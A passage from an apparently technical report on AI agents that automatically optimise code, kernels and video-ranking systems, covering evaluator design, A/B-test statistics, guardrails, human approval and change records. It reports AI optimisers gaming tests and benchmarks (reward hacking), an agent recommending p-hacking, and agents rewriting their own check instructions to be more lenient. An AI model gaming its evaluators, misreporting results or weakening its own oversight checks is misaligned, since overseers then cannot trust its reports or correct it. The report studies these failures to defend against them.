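The most basic precaution is to keep the evaluator where the optimiser can't edit it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each change a coding model submitted in a separate environment, so that nothing the model had altered in its own workspace could affect the tests. The developers also deleted later versions of the code, which could have revealed the reference solution. KernelEvolve has less separation, because its language model writes the code that generates the test inputs.

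Separating the evaluator from the candidate code would not have stopped the ReLU kernel, which did not alter the evaluator. It also would not have stopped RecEvolve from using smaller training batches, because batch size also determined how hard the test was. The developer therefore has to find everything the evaluator takes from the candidate and set it in advance.

Hidden tests can catch shortcuts that depend on knowing the test inputs, depending on how the hidden inputs differ from the visible ones. A test that changed only the dimensions of the ReLU inputs would have missed the exploit, because the kernel used a correct method for any other dimensions. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions and changed the values. They warn that models could anticipate their four fixed variations, and that an agent told which tests it failed could adjust its program to pass them without fixing the underlying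 fault. An optimiser that uses hidden-test scores to choose parent programs would have the same problem, so the developer should reserve some tests for the final program.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of gaming in programming tasks, found that a language model reading the solutions was highly effective at detecting gaming in unambiguous cases, and that hidden tests added little to what the model could detect. Language models also make mistakes as judges. Two of the six kernels that both of Zhang and colleagues' judges flagged were legitimate. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) combines a judge with a conventional program that checks whether the new kernel's code can ever run, since some submissions define a kernel and never use it.

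Stricter checks can also reject good work. In the KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, a repair that blocked real exploits also blocked a standard PyTorch function for loading custom code. The reference solution they used to check for such mistakes didn't need that function, so nothing in the loop revealed the error.

Using several metrics helps to catch such changes if the metrics can fail in different ways. AUC would have helped to expose RecEvolve's smaller batches because it doesn't depend on the number of wrong videos. For kernels, memory use is a useful second measure, since 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had a higher peak memory use than PyTorch. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the AI company caught a case of gaming by comparing benchmarks. One training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose by 20% over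 a weekend, but other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The comparison wouldn't have helped if the same exploit had worked on all of them.

Developers can also score the winner again on fresh data. In the formula $S = V + B + \varepsilon$, this gives a new $\varepsilon$, which removes the advantage of a lucky first score. The bias $B$ stays the same if the evaluator is unchanged. With batches of 1,024, the model in the table would again score about 0.72, however many new users it was tested on. Re-scoring therefore protects against luck and overfitting, but protecting against gaming usually requires a different evaluator as well.

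Implausibly large gains deserve a closer look. For kernels, *SOL-ExecBench* calculates a lower limit on the running time from the hardware:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}}, \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right).$$

An NVIDIA B200 chip can move 8 terabytes of data per second. Applying ReLU to one gigabyte of numbers means reading one gigabyte and writing another, which takes at least 0.25 milliseconds. A kernel that returns its input unchanged finishes far sooner, and a measured time below that limit triggers an audit. The limit depends only on the dimensions of the data, so a kernel that legitimately exploits repeated values can also finish in less time.

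Large gains can be genuine. Ye and colleagues, for example, obtained a proved speedup of over 4,000 times. Small false gains are harder to notice. A kernel that skips a tenth of its work usually still takes longer than the minimum time the hardware allows, and ranking models have no comparable limit. YouTube launches changes that raise its main metric by 0.05%, so a false gain of that size in an offline score would look like ordinary progress.

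## Live experiments as a test of automated changes

A live A/B test is harder to game than an offline score, because a program optimiser can't choose the users or decide how they react. YouTube and the Chinese video company Kuaishou therefore use live tests to decide which automated changes to launch. But agents can propose far more changes than engineers did. With more tests, more useless changes pass by chance, and more small harms go undetected and add up.

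### What an A/B test can establish

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the change. If the average user watches for $\bar Y_1$ minutes with the change and $\bar Y_0$ without it, the estimated effect is $d = \bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0$. The 95% confidence interval is $d \pm 1.96\,s$, where the standard error $s$ measures how much $d$ would vary between repeated tests.

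Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the usual formula for the number of users each group needs:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much users differ and $\delta$ is the effect to be detected. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting $\delta$, the squared bracket is 7.85. If $\sigma$ is as large as the average, detecting a 1% change takes about 157,000 users per group. Detecting a 0.05% change takes 63 million, so only the largest services can measure gains as small as those YouTube's agents produce.

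### What a test can miss

A two-week test measures only the effects that appear within two weeks. Misleading video titles, for example, might raise viewing by 0.5% at first but reduce viewers' trust in the service a little every month. If the effect on viewing falls by 0.2 percentage points a month, it turns negative after two and a half months, long after the launch.

A/B tests also assume that the version one user gets doesn't affect other users. Suppose an advertiser's daily budget pays for 90 clicks, shared between the two groups. A new model shows the advertiser's ads more readily, so the test group uses 60 clicks and the control group gets 30. The new model seems to double the clicks, but after launch the budget still pays for only 90. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025) describes thousands of concurrent experiments in Meta's advertising system, with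 feedback loops between its stages, so such interference is a practical concern. Interference can also hide harm, as when Facebook's ranking change encouraged political parties to write angrier posts for everyone.

An average can conceal harm to a small group. If 1% of users watch 5% less and everyone else watches 0.1% more, the average rises by about 0.05%. A test with 63 million users per group would include about 630,000 of the affected users on each side, more than enough to detect a 5% loss. But somebody has to look at those users separately, and a service can divide its users into thousands of groups by age, country, language and habits. Among 1,000 unaffected groups, about 25 would show a significant loss by chance. A much stricter threshold would still detect a 5% loss in a group this large, but might miss a loss of 0.3%.

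Looking at more groups of users doesn't help if the company never recorded what distinguishes them, or if it doesn't measure the harm. A test that tracks only viewing and complaints will not reveal lost sleep, however many users take part.

### A hundred useless changes

At the two-sided 5% level, a change that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant gain and the same chance of looking like a significant loss. Of 100 useless changes, about 2.5 will therefore look like significant gains. The share of false gains among all apparent winners is

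$$F = \frac{0.025\,\pi}{0.025\,\pi + P\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of useless changes and $P$ the chance that a test detects a real gain. If 90% of changes are useless and tests detect 80% of the real gains, 22% of the winners are false. If the real gains are so small that tests detect only 27% of them, 45% are false.

Such rates occur in practice. An analysis cited by Schultzberg, covering nearly 5,000 effects from the testing company Optimizely, estimated that about 70% of the effects were zero and that 18–25% of the significant results were false discoveries. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) reports simulations in which 80% of the effects were zero and up to half of the discoveries were false.

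Measuring more metrics makes false positives more likely. With $m$ independent metrics, each tested at the 5% level, the chance that a useless change appears to move at least one significantly, in either direction, is $1 - 0.95^m$, or 34% for eight metrics. Checking one metric repeatedly also raises the risk. If an engineer checks a useless change up to ten times at regular intervals, stopping as soon as the result is significant, the chance of a false positive is about 19%.

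Sequential tests set a stricter threshold at each look at the results, which limits the false positives that repeated looks cause. In one standard version with ten looks, each requires a p-value below about 0.011 instead of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the change does nothing. Spotify uses such tests almost exclusively, according to Schultzberg. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) reports a false-positive rate of 5.0% in simulations with 100 analyses per test.

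YouTube's online agent ends the tests of weak candidates early. This doesn't create false winners, but launching a change as soon as its result becomes statistically significant would. Wang and colleagues don't explain how YouTube decides when a test has run long enough, and they describe no correction for checking results repeatedly or for the number of candidates tested.

Agents can also help people fool themselves about test results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's ABTest Agent, which fetches and diagnoses test results but leaves the launch decision to people. In a number of sessions it recommended p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives the desired result), for example by suggesting that days with unfavourable readings be removed. One experimenter asked whether the change was significant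 in any seven-day period. A two-week test contains eight such periods, so even a useless change has several chances to appear significant. An analyst once needed hours for such a search, but the agent answers in seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for such requests.

### Why winners look better than they are

Luck also inflates the measured effects of real gains. YouTube's test of the RMSprop update rule measured a gain of 0.06%, give or take 0.03 percentage points, which implies a standard error of about 0.015. Suppose another change has a true effect of $\delta = 0.02\%$ and YouTube tests it with the same precision. The measured effect must exceed about 0.03% to be significant, so every significant result is an overestimate. On average, the significant results show

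$$\delta + s\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)} = 0.039\%, \qquad a = 1.96 - \frac{\delta}{s},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the normal curve. That is almost twice the true effect. A change with a true effect of 0.06% would pass nearly every time, so its measured effect would hardly be inflated.

Inflated estimates make forecasts worse, but a company that launches the candidate with the highest score may still have chosen well. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the loss from picking the wrong version depends only on which version the company picks, not on its estimated effect.

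Testing the winner again on new users gives an unbiased estimate of its effect. A useless change has a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking like a significant gain twice. But a real gain of 0.02% would pass two tests of the same size only 7% of the time, so a company that required both passes would lose most of its small improvements. With four times as many users, the second test would detect the gain about 76% of the time.

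False-discovery control needs no second test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values of $m$ tests from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries to $q$ if the tests are independent. With 100 tests and $q = 10\%$, accepting eight results requires the eighth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.008. The stricter Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.0005.

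Schultzberg prefers Bonferroni for launch decisions because each false launch creates real work for a particular team. False-discovery control comes from genetics, where researchers test thousands of hypotheses and can tolerate some errors among many discoveries. His argument concerns several metrics within one experiment, but an automated search that launches dozens of changes is more like the genetics case. Either method would be an improvement for a team that applies no correction across its experiments.

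### Small harms that add up

A guardrail that applies to each launch separately doesn't limit the total. Suppose a company lets each launch raise complaints by at most 1%, and twenty launches each raise them by 0.9%. All twenty pass, but together they raise complaints by

$$1.009^{20} - 1 \approx 19.6\%.$$

Each A/B test compares the new version with the current one, which already includes the earlier launches, so no single test measures the combined effect of a year's launches. A holdback group that stays on the January version all year would reveal that effect. If the launches had together caused a large rise in complaints, users in this group would complain far less than everyone else by December.

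To maintain a holdback group, engineers have to keep old code running, and users in the group miss out on improvements. If the old ranking model no longer learns from new data, it also gets worse with age, which makes the later launches look better than they are. The comparison shows only the combined effect of the launches, so the company needs further tests to find out which ones caused it.

A cumulative budget takes fewer resources. The company adds up the measured effects of all launches on complaints and blocks any launch that would push the total over a yearly limit. With a limit of 3%, the first three launches would pass and the fourth would be blocked, because it would bring the total to 3.6%.

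A budget for total harm has to include effects too small to be statistically significant. Suppose 200 launches each raise complaints by 0.02%, and each test has a standard error of 0.05%. The total increase is about 4%, with a standard error of only 0.7%, but a budget that counted only significant harms would miss nearly all of it because hardly any test would show a significant increase.

Even a complete budget will tend to underestimate the total harm, because a change is more likely to pass the guardrail when the test happens to underestimate its harm. A holdback group avoids this bias because it provides a new measurement of the launches' combined effect.

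### AgentX from idea to verdict

Kuaishou's AgentX system handles a ranking change from the initial idea to deciding whether it passed its live test. *AgentX* (AgentX team, 2026) describes a three-week deployment on the company's main video feed and in a commercial area called "life service".

A brainstorming agent proposes up to five ideas per round, drawing on past experiments, system documentation, usage data and research papers. After automated checks and human review, a second agent writes the code, which has to pass its own checks. An evaluation agent then handles the live test:

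1. It assigns traffic. Kuaishou divides users into separate buckets so that experiments don't interfere with each other's settings. AgentX splits them by account or by device, depending on the change, and can check beforehand that the groups behaved alike.
2. It starts with a canary release. The change must run on limited traffic for a minimum period, and the rollout stops if monitoring detects instability.
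3. It reduces random variation with CUPED, a standard method that uses each user's behaviour before the test.
4. It returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard, with the reasons and any caveats.

CUPED replaces a user's result $Y$ with

$$Y' = Y - \theta\,(X - \bar X), \qquad \theta = \frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{\text{Var}(X)},$$

where $X$ is the same user's earlier result and $\bar X$ the average earlier result. Somebody who always watches a lot then no longer distorts the average of the group she happens to be in. The variance falls by the factor $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. If $\rho$ is 0.7, the test needs only about half as many users. When earlier data are unsuitable, AgentX falls back on simpler comparisons.

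A change is kept only if it produces a significant gain above a minimum size and does no unacceptable damage to the guardrail metrics. AgentX stores the causes of failures so that later rounds can avoid them.

AgentX went through this process twice with one idea, which was to raise watch time by favouring videos that people share, save or replay. The first version multiplied the base score $B$ by $1 + \beta P$, where $P$ predicts these actions. Watch time per person rose by 0.034%, and a separate measure called "user watch time" rose by 0.021%, but the team calls these gains statistically unreliable. Device usage among people aged 18 to 30 fell by 0.032%. AgentX concluded that the signal also rewarded bait. The second version counted $P$ only above a threshold, adjusted the weight to how active a user was, and started from a base score aimed at viewing duration. User watch time rose by 0.071%.

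The second version may well be better, but the published results include no confidence intervals. The first result was unreliable, so AgentX may have been explaining random variation. The team reports that the user-experience guardrails remained stable in the second test, but gives no new figure for the younger users.

### What the 0.561% means

AgentX produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified for full rollout. Nearly two thirds of the rejections were due to unavailable settings, which another experiment was often using. By the team's count, eight rollouts on the main feed raised time spent in the app by 0.561%, and two in life service added over 100 million yuan in annualised revenue.

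About 95 of the live tests took place on the main feed. If 87 of those changes were useless, about two would have looked like significant gains by chance, so about two of the eight winners could be false. The minimum effect size may have excluded some false winners. But the option to extend a test makes a false winner more likely, unless the final threshold is stricter.

The team doesn't explain how it calculated the 0.561%. The eight rollouts average 0.07%, close to the 0.071% in the example above, so the figure is probably a sum of separate test results. *MUSE* (2025) cites Lee and Shen (2018), who showed that such sums overstate the total effect when they include only significant experiments. The joint effect of two changes is also smaller than the sum if they gain partly from the same users' attention.

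A holdback group would settle both questions. Kuaishou appears to have such groups, because settings reserved for "holdout" experiments blocked some of AgentX's ideas, but the team reports no result from one. Three weeks was also too short to show whether the extra app time lasts.

### Guardrails that trade one measure for another

AgentX's guardrails combine several business measures into one "lifetime-value exchange score". A change that causes a moderate loss on one measure goes to people for review, and it can be allowed as an exception if it brings a large enough gain. Severe losses still block a change.

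The team defends this design by arguing that separate vetoes would stop too many good changes. If a service had ten independent guardrails, and each gave a false alarm for 2.5% of harmless changes, 22% of harmless changes would set off at least one. Schultzberg makes a similar point about launch rules in general, arguing that each additional guardrail makes a good change more likely to be blocked. A single combined score gives fewer false alarms and lets a company accept a tiny loss in one area for a large gain in another.

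A combined score can hide a specific harm. A hypothetical score might add the percentage change in app time to half the percentage change in revenue, then subtract a fifth of the percentage change in reports of upsetting content. A launch that raises app time by 0.3%, revenue by 0.2% and reports by 1.5% would score $0.3 + 0.1 - 0.3 = +0.1$. Twenty such launches would all pass, and reports would rise by about 35%. The score gives each extra report the same weight, although a service where reports have risen by a third may have a different kind of problem.

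Wrong weights do more harm when an optimiser is using them. If the weight on reports of upsetting content is too low, changes that increase both these reports and time spent in the app will score well, and the optimiser will produce more of them. The people who see the upsetting content may also gain nothing from the resulting revenue.

The exception review also has a statistical weakness. It accepts some harm when the measured gain is large, but unusually large measured gains are often partly luck. Kuaishou could repeat the test before granting an exception. The AgentX team publishes neither the weights nor the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the review accepts for a given gain.

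Another Kuaishou system, described by Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, counts each guardrail loss separately. It scores a tested change by

$$U = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} w_j\,\rho_j\,\Delta_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k \in \text{guard}} w_k \max(0, -\rho_k\,\Delta_k).$$

$\Delta$ is the measured change in a metric, $w$ is its weight, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for losses, and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the measurement is more certain. Gains on one guardrail can't cancel losses on another, though a large gain on a core metric can still outweigh them. Because $\rho_k$ reduces the weight of uncertain losses, a badly measured guardrail gives little protection.

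In live tests on 10% of traffic, the best of A/B Agent's five strategies raised the value of goods sold by 4.83%, compared with 2.68% for an expert's strategy. The confidence intervals are so wide that this difference could easily be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues also report gains on all four guardrails, but every interval includes a loss:

| Guardrail | Measured change | Confidence interval |
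|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.078% | −0.08% to +0.23% |
| Value of live-stream sales | +0.812% | −0.43% to +2.05% |
| Value of sales on the whole platform | +0.188% | −0.38% to +0.76% |
| Orders on the whole platform | +0.288% | −0.01% to +0.59% |

A non-inferiority test would be stricter, because the interval must exclude losses beyond a set limit. With a limit of 0.2%, watch time and platform orders would pass, but the two sales measures would fail. Platform-wide sales may not have risen, so some of the 4.83% could be purchases that people would otherwise have made elsewhere in the app.

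### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

YouTube's engineers write the guardrails into the online agent's prompt. The published version contains the line "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%". Wang and colleagues do not describe a program that checks the agent's ranking of candidates against this limit. If the agent ignores the limit, the engineers who review the results can still block the launch, but a harmful test may have run for days by then.

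The line in the prompt is also ambiguous. If a test shows a rise of 0.9% with an interval from 0.5% to 1.3%, it isn't clear whether the candidate complies. An engineer who enforced the limit in code would have to decide:

```
if effect["metric_3"].upper_bound > 0.01:
    stop(test)
```

This rule uses the upper end of the interval, so it would stop the test, and it would do so every time.

Meta's ABTest Agent uses code wherever possible. The language model chooses which analyses to run, but ordinary programs calculate every reported number and reject dates on which the experiment wasn't running. A report goes out only if every section is complete and every table comes from an approved tool. Daley and colleagues note that a language model can't follow an instruction it never loads, and that this failure produces no error message. The agent's answers were noticeably less accurate when they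 let it answer forum questions without these checks. They attribute this to the missing checks, although forum questions may also be harder.

Lees and Martin Montull list other automatic barriers in Meta's advertising system: a validator that can block an experiment before it starts, health checks during a gradual rollout and a "big red button". Such controls are best at catching crashes and bad predictions. AgentX can change only settings on an approved list, but a language model with written instructions judges whether the guardrails have held.

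Code enforces only what its author thought of. All twenty launches that raise complaints by 0.9% would pass the rule above if their intervals were narrow enough, whereas a person or a language model reading the full record might notice the trend. The engineer can add a second rule that compares the current service with the holdback group:

```
if total_vs_holdback["metric_3"].upper_bound > 0.03:
    block_new_launches()
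```

If the comparison has a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, this rule would block new launches after the third, when the measured total is 2.7% and the upper end of its interval is 3.1%.

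## Permissions, human approval and records

Companies also control a program optimiser by limiting what it can access or modify, requiring a person's approval at certain points, and keeping records that let someone reconstruct a change later.

### One faulty change

In an invented example, a video service ranks videos by

$$S = W - 20D,$$

where $W$ is the predicted watch time in minutes and $D$ the predicted chance that the user will press "not interested". An agent changes $W$ from minutes to seconds and explains that seconds are more precise.

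| Video | Watch time | $D$ | Score with minutes | Score with seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 6 minutes | 0.20 | 2.0 | 356.0 |
| Cookery | 4 minutes | 0.02 | 3.6 | 239.6 |

The prank video now comes first instead of the cookery video. The agent hasn't changed the penalty, but the penalty now counts for a sixtieth as much relative to watch time.

Denying the agent permission to edit any part of the formula prevents this change, even if nobody has understood the fault. Protecting only the penalty would not prevent it, because the agent edits the other half of the formula.

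Human approval depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who sees only a summary of the live test may approve the launch because watch time rose, and miss a mismatch between the two halves that they might have noticed by reading the code.

A record can't prevent the launch, but if complaints rise over the following months, an engineer can look up every change to the formula. She can see that the only benefit claimed for this one was more precision, and restore the minutes. Without a record, she might attribute the complaints to a change in viewers' expectations.

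### Where people approve changes

The deployed ranking systems differ in how much they do between one human decision and the next:

| System | What a person decides | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's agents | Which research idea to pursue | The engineer supplies the idea |
| | Whether the result is good enough | Metrics from the live test |
| A-MLE | Which hypothesis to test | Proposed techniques, with reasons based on the model's current state |
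| | Which experiments to run | The planned runs and their computing cost |
| | Whether the results hold up | Run results and statistical analysis |
| | Whether to send the proposal to normal review | Experiment design, results, confidence intervals and a recommendation |
| Ranking Engineer Agent | What the agent may access | A preflight checklist |
| | Whether to start | The plan and its estimated computing cost |
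| | Whether to give final approval | Not published |
| AgentX | Which ideas to build | A shortlist screened by another agent |
| | Whether to create the live test and widen the rollout | A summary with links to the code and trial runs |

YouTube's agents have the most freedom, because users see their changes before the final human review that Wang and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues mention only a review of metrics, though an engineer presumably also reads the code before a permanent launch, under Google's rule on code review. In the example above, the metrics would show a rise in watch time.

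A-MLE pauses after each stage, and an engineer can approve the next one, ask for changes or end the session. Gao and colleagues write that these checkpoints catch a hallucinated code change before training starts, but their list has no checkpoint between writing the code and training the model, because A-MLE does both in a single stage. Automatic checks therefore have to catch a bad edit before training. They can detect a call to a function that doesn't exist, but they would miss the switch to seconds because that code runs without errors.

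Meta restricts the Ranking Engineer Agent to the code for its advertising models, and the agent pauses or stops runs that reach the approved budget limits. A budget prevents waste but not harmful objectives, because a model with a harmful objective costs no more to train than one with a good objective. Between approvals, the agent handles failures within preset limits, and engineers check on it periodically. Meta previously needed two engineers for each model, but three engineers now cover eight models. Each engineer now handles about five times as many models and has less time to examine each proposal.

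AgentX's screening agent may pass at most two ideas per round to people, who can approve, revise, defer or reject them. The launch agent's prompt forbids it from creating a live test itself, and from widening a rollout without a person's permission. *AgentX* doesn't say whether the testing platform also enforces these two rules in code.

### AgentX's controls in code

AgentX's list of approved settings excludes the controls that schedule and serve requests. Of the 268 ideas that failed screening, about 20 (7.5%) broke a hard constraint, went beyond the approved list or exceeded the agents' known capabilities.

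Every new strategy is off by default. In simplified code, a bonus for videos that people are likely to share would look like this:

```
score = base_score
if flags["share_bonus"]:      # off unless an experiment turns it on
    score = base_score * (1 + beta * p_share)
```

Adding this code to the production system changes nothing for users. The experiment turns the bonus on only for its test group, and an engineer can undo the change by turning the switch off. The coding agent may force a strategy on for trial runs, but only in a separate debugging copy of the code.

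The coding agent also has to look up each data field before using it. Before AgentX had this rule, the agent could invent a field with a plausible name and write code that looked reasonable but read the wrong data. In other cases, it wrote a correct strategy but failed to connect it to the serving system, so the strategy silently did nothing. A live test of such a strategy would compare two identical services, and AgentX might wrongly conclude that the idea had failed.

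For offline experiments on ranking models, AgentX separates facts from judgements. A language model may judge whether an idea is promising, but an ordinary program extracts the AUC from the raw training log by matching a fixed text pattern. Several "expert" agents assess each proposal without seeing one another's opinions, and another program counts their votes. A proposal needs at least two thirds of the votes. This prevents a language model from inventing a score or miscounting votes, but it doesn't improve the evaluation, because the program will copy an inflated score if the test was too easy.

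### The gain AgentX refused

Before each offline experiment, AgentX must state why a change should help and which measurements in the training log would confirm this. A checker ensures that the new code records those measurements, and the coding agent gets three attempts to pass. After training, AgentX marks each step of the explanation as verified, broken or unclear, and a gain counts only if every step is verified.

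In one experiment, AgentX added a gate from a research paper to RankMixer, a published ranking model:

$$y = x\,\tanh(V_0 x).$$

Here $x$ is the signal entering the gate, $V_0$ holds the gate's weights, and $\tanh$ turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The starting weights made $V_0x$ almost zero. For example, using single numbers, if $x = 2$ and $V_0 = 0.005$, then $\tanh(0.01)$ is about 0.01 and $y$ is only 0.02, so the gate blocks nearly the whole signal. A small change in $x$ changes $y$ by only about 2% of that amount, so the layers before the gate learn very little through it.

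AUC nevertheless rose by 0.0003. AgentX had declared that the gate would be active, but the log showed values near zero throughout training, so it refused to record the gain. It then changed one line:

$$y = x\,\bigl(1 + \tanh(V_0 x)\bigr).$$

With the same numbers, $y$ is now 2.02, and a small change in $x$ passes through almost unchanged. AUC rose by 0.0022, about seven times the original gain, and every step of the explanation matched the log.

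The check was clearly useful, because a system that used only the score would have recorded a tiny success and might never have found the fault. But *AgentX* gives no margin of error for either gain. A higher score with the gate active also doesn't prove that the gate caused the improvement. To test that, AgentX would have to train the same model several times with and without the gate. It does require evidence from at least two independent runs before it treats a lesson as confirmed, and another agent has to try to refute the explanation.

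The rule can also hold back real improvements. A company that accepted only explained gains might have rejected YouTube's unexplained gain from RMSprop.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

AgentX also rewrites the instructions of its own agents. One language model reads records of past sessions and describes what went wrong, and another edits the instructions of a single agent. AgentX then runs the same tasks with the old and new instructions and scores both results. It adopts the edit if

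$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} > \epsilon$$

and a safety check finds that the edit preserves the required output format, the limits on tools and the rules on human review. $J$ is the score on the replayed tasks and $\epsilon$ the smallest gain that counts.

The replay score rose from 75% to 98% over five rounds of edits to the agent that generates ideas. The most useful edits made the agent state its task and constraints first and explain how each idea would affect the business. But AgentX generates new tasks and scoring criteria each round, so scores from different rounds aren't strictly comparable.

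The replay test gives the coding agent tasks taken from changes that engineers had already approved. The agent sees only the requirements, and a language model compares its code with the engineers' version. To pass, a solution needs a weighted average of at least 4 out of 5 and a correctness score of at least 4. Keeping new behaviour off by default counts for only 10% of the average, so code that scored zero for this and full marks for everything else would still average 4.5 and pass. The test therefore can't replace a strict rule that new features must start switched off.

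The replay test also depends on the language model that scores it. *AgentX* describes a case in which a language model misdiagnosed a failure and proposed a harmful edit, and the score fell from 3.67 to 1.80. The team argues that the system is safe against such mistakes because the replay test rejects edits that lower the score. The test rejected this edit, but a harmful edit can pass if the scoring model misses the same problem as the model that wrote it.

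This matters most when the agent being edited is itself a check. AgentX has edited the agent that screens ideas, for example. Suppose a company tests old and new instructions for a screening agent on 20 good ideas and 20 bad ones:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas accepted | 16 | 19 |
| Bad ideas accepted | 2 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 34 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

If the test contained only good ideas, the new, more lenient instructions would look better even though they make the screening agent worse. Rewarding an optimiser for successful launches favours these instructions, because they let more of its ideas through. Somebody who doesn't benefit from the extra launches should therefore approve edits to checks, but *AgentX* doesn't describe anyone in that role. The test should also include changes that a good check must reject.

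AgentX's production figures show why this is hard to judge from results alone. Over three weeks, the share of ideas that passed screening rose from 15% to 45%, which the team presents as a sign of better ideas. Launchable results rose from two to five a week, but the number of experiments running at once rose from 15 to 60, so weekly launchable results per 100 running experiments fell from about 13 to 8. With so few launchable results, the drop could be due to chance, but more lenient screening would produce much the same figures.

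### Can reviewers keep up?

If a team runs a hundred experiments a week and spends half an hour reviewing each one, the reviews take 50 hours, more than one engineer's working week. The best evidence on how such a workload affects review comes from ordinary software development.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Over the study period, review changed considerably:

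| | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes with automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. People commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. The number of changes that no other person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, as the total grew and their share of it rose from 11% to 32%.

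The quality measures didn't get worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. Reviewers still scrutinised AI-written code. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, it received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval.

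In public code, human review is also less common among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without visible signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, it fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were common, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

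Developers also report that they review code differently since AI-assisted coding began. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked about this change, 71% said they now concentrated more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This could help with changes to ranking code, where the main question is often what the code is for. But developers also described shallow or skipped reviews and worried about relying too much on AI reviewers. Those who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume.

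None of these studies measures how many faults reviewers miss. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which asked reviewers for their views, calls for controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. No well-known experiment has tested these effects in reviews of changes to ranking systems. Gao and colleagues report that A-MLE's proposals passed human review at a much higher rate than earlier ones, and that reviewers praised their statistics and documentation. The higher rate may mean that the proposals were better, or that good presentation made reviewers less suspicious.

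A company could measure its reviewers' detection rate itself by planting known faults in proposals and blocking those proposals from release. If reviewers found 35 of 50 planted faults, the estimated rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The company could repeat the test after doubling the number of proposals to see whether the rate fell.

### What a change record should contain

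AgentX records configurations and results, as YouTube's experiment journal does. It also records the files changed, links to trial runs, the reasons for rejection and the method used to reach each live verdict. For offline experiments, it uses a log that lets agents add entries but not rewrite old ones, because an optimiser that could edit the log could remove evidence of its own mistakes.

For the switch from minutes to seconds, a useful record would contain:

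| Entry | Example | Use in a later investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change | $W$ replaced by $60W$ | Shows what altered the ranking |
| Reason and expected effect, written before the test | "More precise; order unchanged" | Allows a comparison with what happened |
| Versions of the data, evaluator, language model and agent instructions | The versions used on 3 March | Allows someone to repeat the test |
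| Results and number of candidates tried | Watch time up 0.3%, best of 40 | Shows how much could be luck |
| Approver and evidence shown | One engineer, metrics only | Shows that nobody had read the code |
| Switch and later changes that depend on it | `watch_seconds`; two later launches | Shows how to undo the change safely |

The record should include the agent's instructions, because in AgentX these may change from one week to the next. The agent's stated reason for a change needs separate confirmation, because a language model can write a convincing explanation for a change that works for another reason or doesn't work at all.

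More detail isn't always better for the person approving a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* says that records of a change's origin, tests and rationale might help reviewers, but that researchers still need to find out which kinds of evidence do. A company can store everything for investigators and show the reviewer a short page with the code, the expected effect and any result that contradicts it.

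### Which changes could skip approval

Organisations disagree about whether people need to review every change. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, a software company that instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian project, which develops an operating system, require people to review every change.

A simple calculation suggests that neither rule suits a large online service. Reviewing a change is worthwhile if

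$$p\,r\,h > c,$$

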